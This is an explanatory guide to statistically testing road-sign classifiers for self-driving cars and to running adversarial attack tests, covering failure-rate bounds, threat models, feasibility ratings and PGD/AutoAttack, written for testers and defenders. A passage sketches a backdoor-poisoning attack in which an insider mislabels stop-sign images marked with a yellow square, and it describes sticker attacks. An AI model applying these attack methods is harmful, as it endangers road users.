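If the classifier reads 3,000 foggy images without an error, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate in that fog is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (The exact bound is 0.0998%.) The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without an error. It is not the probability that this particular classifier's failure rate is at most 0.1%, which also depends on what testers knew beforehand.

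Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many cases, so a bound of one in a million needs three million images read without error. The 3 in the formula is for 95% confidence, and it becomes 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends the general formula because researchers with small samples may want a different confidence level. With one misread image in 3,000, the 95% limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and testers who want to allow one error and still show 0.1% need about 4,750 images.

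Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that zero events do not show that a drug is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. This matters for signs too, because the bound doubles to 6/n if the people who check the classifier's answers notice only half of its errors.

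Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often the case arises. A car that passes 50 signs on a foggy day would misread about one sign every 20 foggy days. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would misread 5,000 signs per foggy day. The makers would also have to know how many of those errors lead to danger.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to whole vehicles, treating each mile as one case. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

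That is the minimum, since it assumes that no one dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At that rate, the test would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the fleet's rate is no higher.

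Driverless cars have since covered the distance that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. With no deaths, that would give an upper limit of 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Counting this death alone raises Waymo's upper limit to about 1.75. Kalra and Paddock's human rate includes every road death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison could leave this one out only by leaving comparable deaths out of the human rate too.

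Testing gives much stronger evidence about common events than about rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta. A driver with that rate has a 30% chance of covering the distance without such a crash, so a record with none would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers.

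### Three assumptions

The bound holds only if the test cases are independent, the sample is representative and the system stays the same. Each of these conditions often fails in practice.

Images of one sign are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, and those images may show only a handful of signs in the same fog. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

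effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of images per sign, and r is the correlation between results on images of the same sign, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 30 images of each of 100 signs and r = 0.5, the 3,000 images give about as much evidence as 194 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If r is 1, they give only as much evidence as 100 independent images, and the bound is 3%. Testers can reduce the problem by using one image per sign and spreading the signs over many days and places.

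A sample is representative if it contains each condition as often as the car will meet it. Suppose that a tenth of the fog on a car's routes is dense, that the classifier misreads 5% of signs in dense fog, and that all 3,000 test images show light fog. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound, although the testers calculated the bound correctly. Driving records can be unrepresentative too. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's record comes only from city roads that the company had already mapped, whereas the rate of 1.09 deaths covers roads of every kind. A lack of recorded incidents also doesn't necessarily show that cars can handle a condition. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although the regulator's data showed no Waymo incidents of this kind in Phoenix.

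Makers also change their systems often, and miles driven before a software update are, strictly, evidence about the old version. Waymo says its operating environment also changed substantially between two of its safety analyses, with airport trips among the additions. Testers can rerun stored images on a new version in minutes, but they can't rerun miles driven on the road. However, developers who see which images fail will fix those failures, and then the 3,000 images no longer support the bound and testers need new ones. Testing many versions and choosing one that passes has a similar effect. If each of 20 versions has a true failure rate of 0.1%, and each faces its own fresh set of 3,000 images, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes without an error.

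### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When software generates the disturbance, testers can avoid waiting for rare failures to turn up by chance. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which physicists devised around 1950 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier. It breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones. For noise on a photograph of a stop sign it works like this:

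1. Draw 10,000 random noise patterns and add each one to the photograph.
2. For each noisy image, take the classifier's highest score for any wrong class and subtract its score for "stop". The result, s, is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero when the classifier errs.
3. Keep the 1,000 patterns with the highest s, which are the closest to causing an error. The lowest s among them becomes the new level.
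4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Then alter each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. The steps follow a rule that keeps the patterns distributed as the original noise would be if one saw only patterns above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the patterns cause an error, and record the share that do.

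The estimated failure rate is the share of patterns kept in each round, multiplied together, times the share that cause errors at the end. If six rounds each kept 10% and 30% of the final patterns caused errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in ten million. Plain sampling would need about 320 million draws to find 96 failures, the number required for 20% precision. Splitting, with 1,000 small steps per pattern, needs about 60 million runs of the classifier. Its advantage grows as failures get rarer. At a failure rate a million times lower, plain sampling would need 320 trillion draws and splitting about 120 million runs.

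Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which can prove that no allowed input breaks a given rule, had already shown that inputs could break 172 of 500 rules. Plain sampling, with ten billion random draws per rule, found no violations for 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations of them all. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling. For the other 328 rules, both methods correctly returned zero. A zero from splitting means only that the estimate fell below a set threshold. Without that threshold, the program would never stop on a rule that no input can break.

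Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the estimate into a pass-or-fail test with a stated chance of error. The tester sets a critical failure rate, say one in ten billion. The program keeps a small set of noise patterns, as few as two. At each step it discards the pattern farthest from causing an error and replaces it with a new random one that is closer. The system fails the test if every pattern in the set causes an error within a fixed number of steps, and passes otherwise. Tit and colleagues calculate the number of steps so that a system with a failure rate above the critical one passes at most, for example, 1% of the time.

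With two patterns and that 1% limit, a critical rate of one in ten billion takes 64 steps. At 40 runs of the network per step, which Tit and colleagues used in two of their experiments, that is 2,560 runs. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure to give the same confidence. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so a critical rate of 10⁻³⁰ takes only 167 steps. The 1% limit is exact only if each new pattern is independent of the old ones, and a finite number of small random changes makes them only approximately independent.

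One experiment tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The noise could change each pixel value by up to a fixed share, and the critical rate was 10⁻¹⁵. The network passed on 81 photographs when the limit was 0.02, on 71 at 0.03 and on 59 at 0.06. The test used at most about 1,500 runs of the network per photograph. The network can fail the test on a photograph even if noise rarely causes an error, because a failure rate of one in a trillion is enough.

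A second experiment exposed a limit of the approach. Tit and colleagues checked 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions against five rules, and compared the results with those of a formal verifier. The statistical test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe. It also passed 9 of the 112 cases in which the verifier had established that some input breaks the rule, even with a critical rate of 10⁻⁵⁰. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. In those nine cases, the failures occupy so little of the input space that random draws would almost never hit them. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset later proposed an estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects its scores.

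### When nobody knows the distribution

All these estimates depend on a description of the disturbance, so even a very precise estimate is wrong if it assumes the wrong kind of noise. Researchers usually assume Gaussian or uniform noise because it is convenient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead limit only how much the noise can change an image, then search within that limit for the distribution under which the network does worst. Their program represents each candidate as a mixture of several bell curves and adjusts the mixture to lower the network's accuracy on training images. It then draws random noise from the final mixture and measures accuracy on separate test images.

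The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and let each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. Of the images that a ResNet-18 network classified correctly before these changes, the table gives the share it still got right afterwards.

| Source of the change | Still correct |
|---|---|
| uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| learned worst-case distribution | 76.3% |
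| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 0% |

The failure rate under the learned distribution was 23.7%, more than eight times the 2.8% under uniform noise. The gap was smaller for weaker noise, limited to 4 steps, where accuracy was 96.8% under the learned distribution and 99.7% under uniform noise. A tester who doesn't know what noise a camera will produce gets a more cautious estimate from the learned distribution.

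The cautious figure is not a guaranteed minimum, because the program may miss the worst distribution. One comparison in the paper suggests that it did. In theory, the worst noise that can adapt to each image does at least as much harm as the worst noise that can't. With seven bell curves, however, accuracy was 84.2% under the adaptive noise and only 73.3% under the other kind, so the search for adaptive noise had evidently stopped short. For a fog or rain test, the cautious figure may also be far too pessimistic, because most distributions within the limit will never occur on a road.

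Wang and colleagues also prove that their worst-case figure equals adversarial robustness if the search may consider any distribution, including one that gives the same noise pattern every time. Such a repeated pattern is a better model of an attacker who finds one pattern that works and reuses it than of a natural disturbance.

### Find once, use many times

Suppose random noise patterns make a classifier fail once in 10,000 draws. Someone who tries 10,000 patterns finds at least one that works with probability

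1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If a system fails on one in 10,000 patterns, an attacker who tries patterns at random has a 1% chance of finding a failure in 100 tries, 9.5% in 1,000, and 95% in 30,000. The last figure comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule, by which a tester needs 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. A test of n cases without a failure is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who can try more than n patterns.

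Once the attacker has a working pattern, the random failure rate no longer describes the risk. In a million uses, random noise would cause about 100 failures. An attacker who searches during the first 10,000 uses and then repeats one working pattern could cause about 990,000. Measures of random failure cover a single try by an unsophisticated attacker who relies on random noise, but not many tries followed by reuse, so they cover such attackers less fully than Wang and colleagues suggest.

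The calculation assumes that the attacker can make many tries and see the result of each. An online service can limit tries per account. A limit of 100 works well against one person but less well against 1,000 people, because one of them would almost certainly succeed and could tell the others. A car maker cannot limit the tries of someone who has bought the car, removed its computer and run the classifier at a desk.

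It also assumes that a failure repeats. This is a safe assumption for an image file, because the same classifier normally gives the same file the same answer. It is much weaker for a road sign, because distance, light and camera noise change the pixels every time. Random noise that works in a file may be impossible to reproduce on metal, and then it can't be reused. But a printed pattern that works only 30% of the time on the road still causes failures 3,000 times as often as chance would.

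Cost can also stop an attacker. At one cent per try, a search of 10,000 tries costs $100, and an attacker who gains $5 from each reuse recovers that after 20 uses. If each try means printing a sticker and driving past a sign, at $20 a time, the search costs $200,000. The maker can raise the cost further by detecting the pattern and retraining the classifier, which forces the attacker to start a new search. These defences reduce the risk by an amount that depends on the attacker's money and patience, which a test on random noise does not measure.

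Makers can also reduce the failure rate. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training usually does this as a by-product. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a billion random tries would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure. Such a low rate protects well against an attacker who guesses blindly, but poorly against one who can see the classifier's scores. That attacker can run the same multilevel splitting program as the tester, which follows the scores to the failures and collects failing inputs along the way. Webb and colleagues accept this limit on their measure, noting that against an effective adversary the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

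## What must a security test assume about the attacker?

A security test starts from a threat model, the written assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. These assumptions matter because a classifier can withstand blind guessing and still fail against someone who can read its scores. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that without a threat model, a claim that a system is secure is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker without limits could overwrite the numbers that make up the classifier. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, advises developers to decide who the attackers are before designing any defence, because otherwise they may protect the system against the wrong people.

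### The parts of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three attacker goals. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong outputs, such as a misread stop sign. An availability breakdown keeps others from using the system in time, for instance through inputs that make a network compute for much longer than usual. A privacy compromise reveals information about the training data or the model.

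Testers also have to decide which errors count as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". The direction of the error can also matter. Running a real stop sign and braking for a false one create different hazards, and a combined error rate doesn't show how often each occurs.

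An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends white-box tests, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows the design. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Adding the same secret numbers to a classifier's scores every time fails the second condition, because an attacker can compare the scores with the expected ones and subtract the difference. A system that passes a thorough white-box test should also resist attackers who know less, but one that passes only a black-box test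 may not resist attackers who know more.

An attacker's point of access determines what they can change. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, along with the ability to query the model. They also list the label limit, which is whether an attacker who can alter training images can also alter their labels. For a car, the points of access are the image supplier's database, the model file in a software update, the data that the camera sends to the computer, and the street. NIST classes access to either of the last two as control of the inputs, but an attacker who controls the camera's data can set every pixel, while one who alters a street sign can only change the colours on its surface.

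*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, shows how much the demands on an attacker can vary. One attack fed false images into the link between camera and computer, which required special hardware, several experts and access to within about ten centimetres. Some attacks with light worked from ten metres or more.

The perturbation budget is the largest change a test allows the attacker to make. For image files it is usually a limit on how much each pixel's value may change, and for a sign it could be the area that stickers may cover. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers from three major conferences reported results for only one budget, although a slightly larger or smaller budget can change which of two classifiers does better. Suppose network A classifies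 60% of images correctly when pixel values may change by up to 4 steps and 20% at 8 steps, while network B gets 50% and 35%. Network A does better at 4 steps, but B does better at 8. The paper recommends reporting a curve of results over many budgets.

The threat model should also state how many tries the attacker gets and what the attack costs, because an attacker who finds one working pattern can reuse it. Schneider notes that designing an attack can cost far more than launching it, since the designer can package the result so that almost anyone can use it. The threat model for a system that reads signs should therefore give separate costs for finding a sticker pattern and for printing and applying it.

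### Three attackers at one stop sign

The table describes three invented attackers who all want cars to drive past the same stop sign.

| | Passer-by with paint | Researcher with a copy of the model | Insider at the image supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | any misreading | "speed limit 45" | "speed limit 45" when a chosen mark is present |
| Knowledge | none | complete | the training images |
| Access | the sign | the sign, after work on the copy | the training images, later the sign |
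| Budget | whatever paint can do | a few small stickers | 200 of 100,000 images, one small mark |
| Tries | a handful | unlimited on the copy | one or two training runs |
| Main cost | a can of paint | weeks of skilled work | dismissal or prosecution |

To test against the passer-by, engineers can give paint and tape to people who know nothing about machine learning and record how many of their signs the car misreads. Such people can fool a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues collected photographs that ordinary people had used to fool a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that no one had yet broken within its stated budget. They drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

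If a passer-by paints on a road sign and leaves without learning whether any car misread it, testers can estimate a failure rate much as they do for fog. But if the passer-by watches how cars react and tries again, the test has to account for a search for markings that cause misreadings.

The researcher would instead have testers give an attack team the model, its defences and plenty of computing time, and have the team look for stickers within the budget that fool the model. The test should establish whether such a pattern exists and still works on the real sign, rather than how often random paint causes errors.

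The insider adds a small yellow square to 200 photographs of stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit 45". If the attack works, the trained network reads ordinary stop signs correctly and misreads any that carry a yellow square. Vassilev and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning, and note that it is the only kind of published attack that needs control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A test in fog would probably miss it, because no foggy image contains the square. A search limited to tiny pixel changes could also miss it, because the square exceeds that limit.

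Testers therefore have to examine how the company collects its data and trains its model. They can check who can change images and labels, and whether the company records each change. They can also plant a few hundred marked images and see whether anyone notices. If the insider can't change labels, a check for wrong labels will find nothing, and the testers need to look for unusual content in correctly labelled images.

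### The dispute over invisible changes

Much published testing assumes an attacker unlike any of these three people. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only within a small mathematical distance, and wins if the classifier errs. Many of the papers justified these rules on security grounds.

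Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely face such limits. They sort the limits into five kinds, from strictest to loosest:

- the altered input must look identical to the original
- it may look different but must keep its content
- it may be any input that would not arouse suspicion
- it must carry some content of a given type, such as an advertisement in a spam email
- it may be anything at all

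"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives realistic cases for four of its five kinds of limit on the attacker. For the fifth, in which the attacker must make a change that nobody can see, it found no convincing product or service. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket gains little from invisible changes to a licence plate, since a misreading may only send the photograph to a human reviewer. A spray or fake mud that also defeats the reviewer works better. At a checkpoint with a human guard, a good mask fools both the guard and the camera, while glasses designed to confuse the software fool only the camera. Similarly, an attacker can cover a stop sign with a bag instead of altering it invisibly.

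They also object to the distance measure, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible yet counts as a large change for most images. An attacker may not need to change anything. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker waits for an ordinary image that the classifier already gets wrong. Several defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

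Limited later evidence on real attackers points the same way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using a model's gradients to get past network intrusion detection software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that some were academic demonstrations, where it was unclear who would want to carry out the attack. However, a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence, because victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it.

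Defenders of small-change tests reply that passing them is a minimum requirement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges that a system that resists small changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but argues that one that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

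Whether a system must pass the small-change test to be secure depends on where the attacker can intervene. An attacker who controls the image file and only has to preserve its content can make every small change and many large ones, so a system that fails the test also fails against this attacker. Someone who paints a sign cannot make those small changes, because paint alters a few areas strongly, leaves the rest of the image alone, and cannot set each camera pixel. For attacks on signs, the claim that passing the test is a "minimum requirement" is therefore a hypothesis that needs evidence.

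Another defence of these tests is that they are a workable proxy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that distance is useful because it can be computed, while nobody can write a formula for "looks like the same thing to a person". It also regards robustness to small changes as the foundation for other kinds of robustness. Goodfellow, a co-author of both Gilmer's paper and the early work that proposed the test, had intended it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 did not seem to carry over. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on RobustBench has since levelled off. *Position* (2025) finds progress slow even on the toy problem, and expects progress to be even harder to track for language models, where researchers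 cannot define the attacks as precisely. These tests remain useful for comparing defences under fixed rules, but a good score doesn't prove that a sign reader resists paint.

Goodfellow disagrees with part of the 2018 paper. He argues that an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find and repeat, so a defence may be worth using even if it lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. If a defence loses 4 percentage points on ordinary images and gains 46 on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy once attacked images make up more than 4/50, or 8%, of the inputs. In a published comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Using this rule requires an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

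### Does an attack have a probability?

Weather records show how often fog occurs on a road, so they can be used to estimate its probability. US agencies that protect infrastructure have also assigned probabilities to terrorist attacks, using the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. The main objections to this approach appear in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) and *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011).

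1. *Attackers respond to the defender's estimates.* Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking may avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and choose the third. The ranking has then defeated itself. Another attacker might pick whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, and so make any ranking come true. Fog does neither.

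2. *Attackers act on their own information.* They can investigate their options before choosing, so the probability of each attack depends on what they discover. The defender may have no way of knowing this.

3. *The factors depend on one another.* Attackers prefer weak targets, so a change in vulnerability also changes the threat. Multiplying the factors as if they were unrelated can rank the risks in the wrong order.

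4. *Risks from one attacker do not add up.* Someone who finds one route closed can take another, so the benefit of a defence depends on what else remains open.

Brown and Cox illustrate the second premise with numbers. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B defends only against B, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, defending only against B still saves 540,000. Defending against both plans saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn beforehand as well as on the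 two success rates.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a related result about budgets in *Nature plays with dice*. The best policy against chance concentrates resources where they reduce expected harm most, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads them to reduce the worst harm still possible. Suppose a car maker has ten units of effort to spend on two weaknesses. Misread stop signs would cause 100 units of harm, and each unit of effort removes 6. Misread yield signs would cause 90, and each unit of effort removes 4. If fog is equally likely to cause either misreading, the maker should spend everything on stop signs, which leaves harms of 40 and 90, an average of 65. But an attacker would then target the yield signs and cause 90 units of harm. Spending five units of effort on each weakness leaves a harm of 70 from either, which is 5 worse on average against fog but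 20 better against an attacker.

Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, do not accept that attacks need separate treatment. They hold that every probability, for attacks as for earthquakes, depends on what the analyst currently knows. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It judged threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break down risk, with risk as some function of the three. This avoids the third premise, because a function need not multiply its inputs as if they were independent.

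Attack frequencies can also be measured in some fields. Email providers see enough spam every day to predict the next day's volume quite well, at least until they change their filters. There is no comparable record of attacks using stickers that fool sign-reading systems, and the well-known examples come from researchers. A manufacturer who puts the probability of such an attack at one in a million is guessing, and the probability could change as soon as someone publishes a pattern that works.

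### Rating how hard an attack is

Car makers can avoid that guess by estimating how much an attack would demand of the attacker. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, combines a rating of this kind, called attack feasibility, with a rating of the harm to give a risk value from 1 to 5. It leaves the method open and offers three examples. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out the most detailed one, which adds up points for five factors:

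| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

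A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The passer-by with paint might score 1 point for easy access to the sign, and so get a high rating. The researcher might need six months (17), expert skill (6), easy access (1) and special equipment (4) to extract the model from a car they bought. The total is 28, which gives a very low rating. Once the researcher publishes the sticker pattern, anyone with a printer can use it with a score of 1, and the rating rises to high. The insider might need a month (4), proficiency (3), confidential knowledge (7) and a moderate window of opportunity (4), for a total of 18 and a medium rating. If the company guards its data well enough to make the window difficult, the total rises to 24 and the rating falls to low.

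Breier and Hou find the same instability in attacks on car electronics. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check of its software. It scores 27 for the first person to develop it and 11, 15 or 21 for someone who follows a published method, depending on whether that person is the car's owner, a workshop or an outsider. The same attack can therefore receive any of the four ratings. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports a similar change. When an attack on a vehicle's internal signals no longer needed the maker's design data, its score fell by 13 points and its rating rose two bands.

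Breier and Hou propose rating an attack by what it requires of someone copying a known method, and giving a component no credit for resistance that no one has documented or tested. Both rules would change the ratings of sticker attacks. Kühr and colleagues rated published camera attacks in the style of the standard. Six of the attacks they classed as physical-world, rather than as attacks on the camera's sensor or the software, used stickers, printed images or specially made objects. Four of these rated low risk and two medium. The five high-risk attacks in the physical-world group all used light, such as projectors and lasers. The sticker attacks scored low largely because they required expertise, special equipment or inside knowledge of the model. Someone who reuses a finished pattern needs much less of these, if the pattern also works on the target car.

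A feasibility rating answers part of Cox's objection because it doesn't require predicting what the attacker will choose. In the standard's example, a threat gets the rating of its easiest route, which fits an attacker who looks for the weakest point. But the rating leaves out motive, so an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out gets the same rating as an easy and profitable one. The points are also still expert judgments, and Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found the results inconsistent, especially for the window of opportunity.

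The same framework helps with the dispute over unrealistic attackers. Breier and Hou say that one attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and demands no more on any of the five factors. A bag over a stop sign dominates a computed sticker if the car drives on in both cases. The maker should deal with the bag first, for instance by having the car check a map of junctions, and then rate the sticker again, since it may now be the easiest attack. Stickers that look like graffiti can also stay on a sign for weeks and mislead many cars, whereas someone will soon remove a bag.

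## How is an attack test run, and what does a pass prove?

In an attack test, testers act as the attacker and look for the most harmful input that the threat model allows. The threat model sets what the attacker may change and by how much. To test a classifier that reads road signs, for example, testers take a photograph it reads correctly and have a computer search for a permitted change that makes it misread the sign. If the search finds one, the classifier fails on that photograph. Its robust accuracy is the share of all photographs that it still reads correctly after the search.

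This figure is only an upper limit on adversarial robustness, so its worth depends on how good the search was.

### Searching for the worst input

A search needs a score that shows whether it is getting closer to an error. Testers usually take a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. The most common one, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 98%, the loss is 0.02, and at 30% it is 1.20. Zhang and colleagues, in *PRBench*, write the search as a maximisation:

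δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, y its correct label, δ a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ the size of that change and L the loss. δ* is the permitted change that gives the highest loss. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8 lets every value change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can try every change. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with a limit of 8 each can take up to 17 settings. The number of combinations has more than 3,700 digits. Testers use projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, which works like this on an image classifier:

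1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the classifier, then work backwards through it to compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, put it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection. Do the same for values below 0 or above 255.
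5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and check whether the classifier errs.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that made PGD the usual test, gives steps 2 to 4 as one formula:

next x = Π[x + α × sign(∇L)]

∇L is the gradient, sign turns each entry into +1, 0 or −1, and Π is the projection. For a pixel that starts at 200, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2, the value rises to 202, 204, 206 and 208 and then stops if the gradient stays positive. If the gradient turns negative, the value falls again.

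The older fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full size ε. It is quick, but a gradient describes the loss accurately only near the point where it is calculated. PGD recalculates the gradient after every small step, so it usually finds more errors.

### Why one search is not enough

PGD can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the limit. Testers therefore run it from several random starting points and count the photograph as a failure if any run succeeds.

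Step size matters too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the usual fixed step size often left PGD stuck at a mediocre result, however many steps it took. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

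Cross-entropy can also make an attack fail. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 5 for "stop" and 3 for "yield", which gives "stop" a probability of 88%. If the maker multiplies every score by 100, the network gives the same answers as before, but the probability of "stop" is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient then becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One network that Croce and Hein tested had this problem. It classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly and 79.7% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so it appeared to resist the attack almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 41.2% with a different loss.

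That other loss divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the highest and the third or a similar lower score, so multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD under each of the two losses with two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for the worst change within a limit. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It needs only the classifier's scores, so a defence that spoils the gradient does not stop it. A photograph counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

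The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four defences on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a limit of about 8 steps.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, other loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
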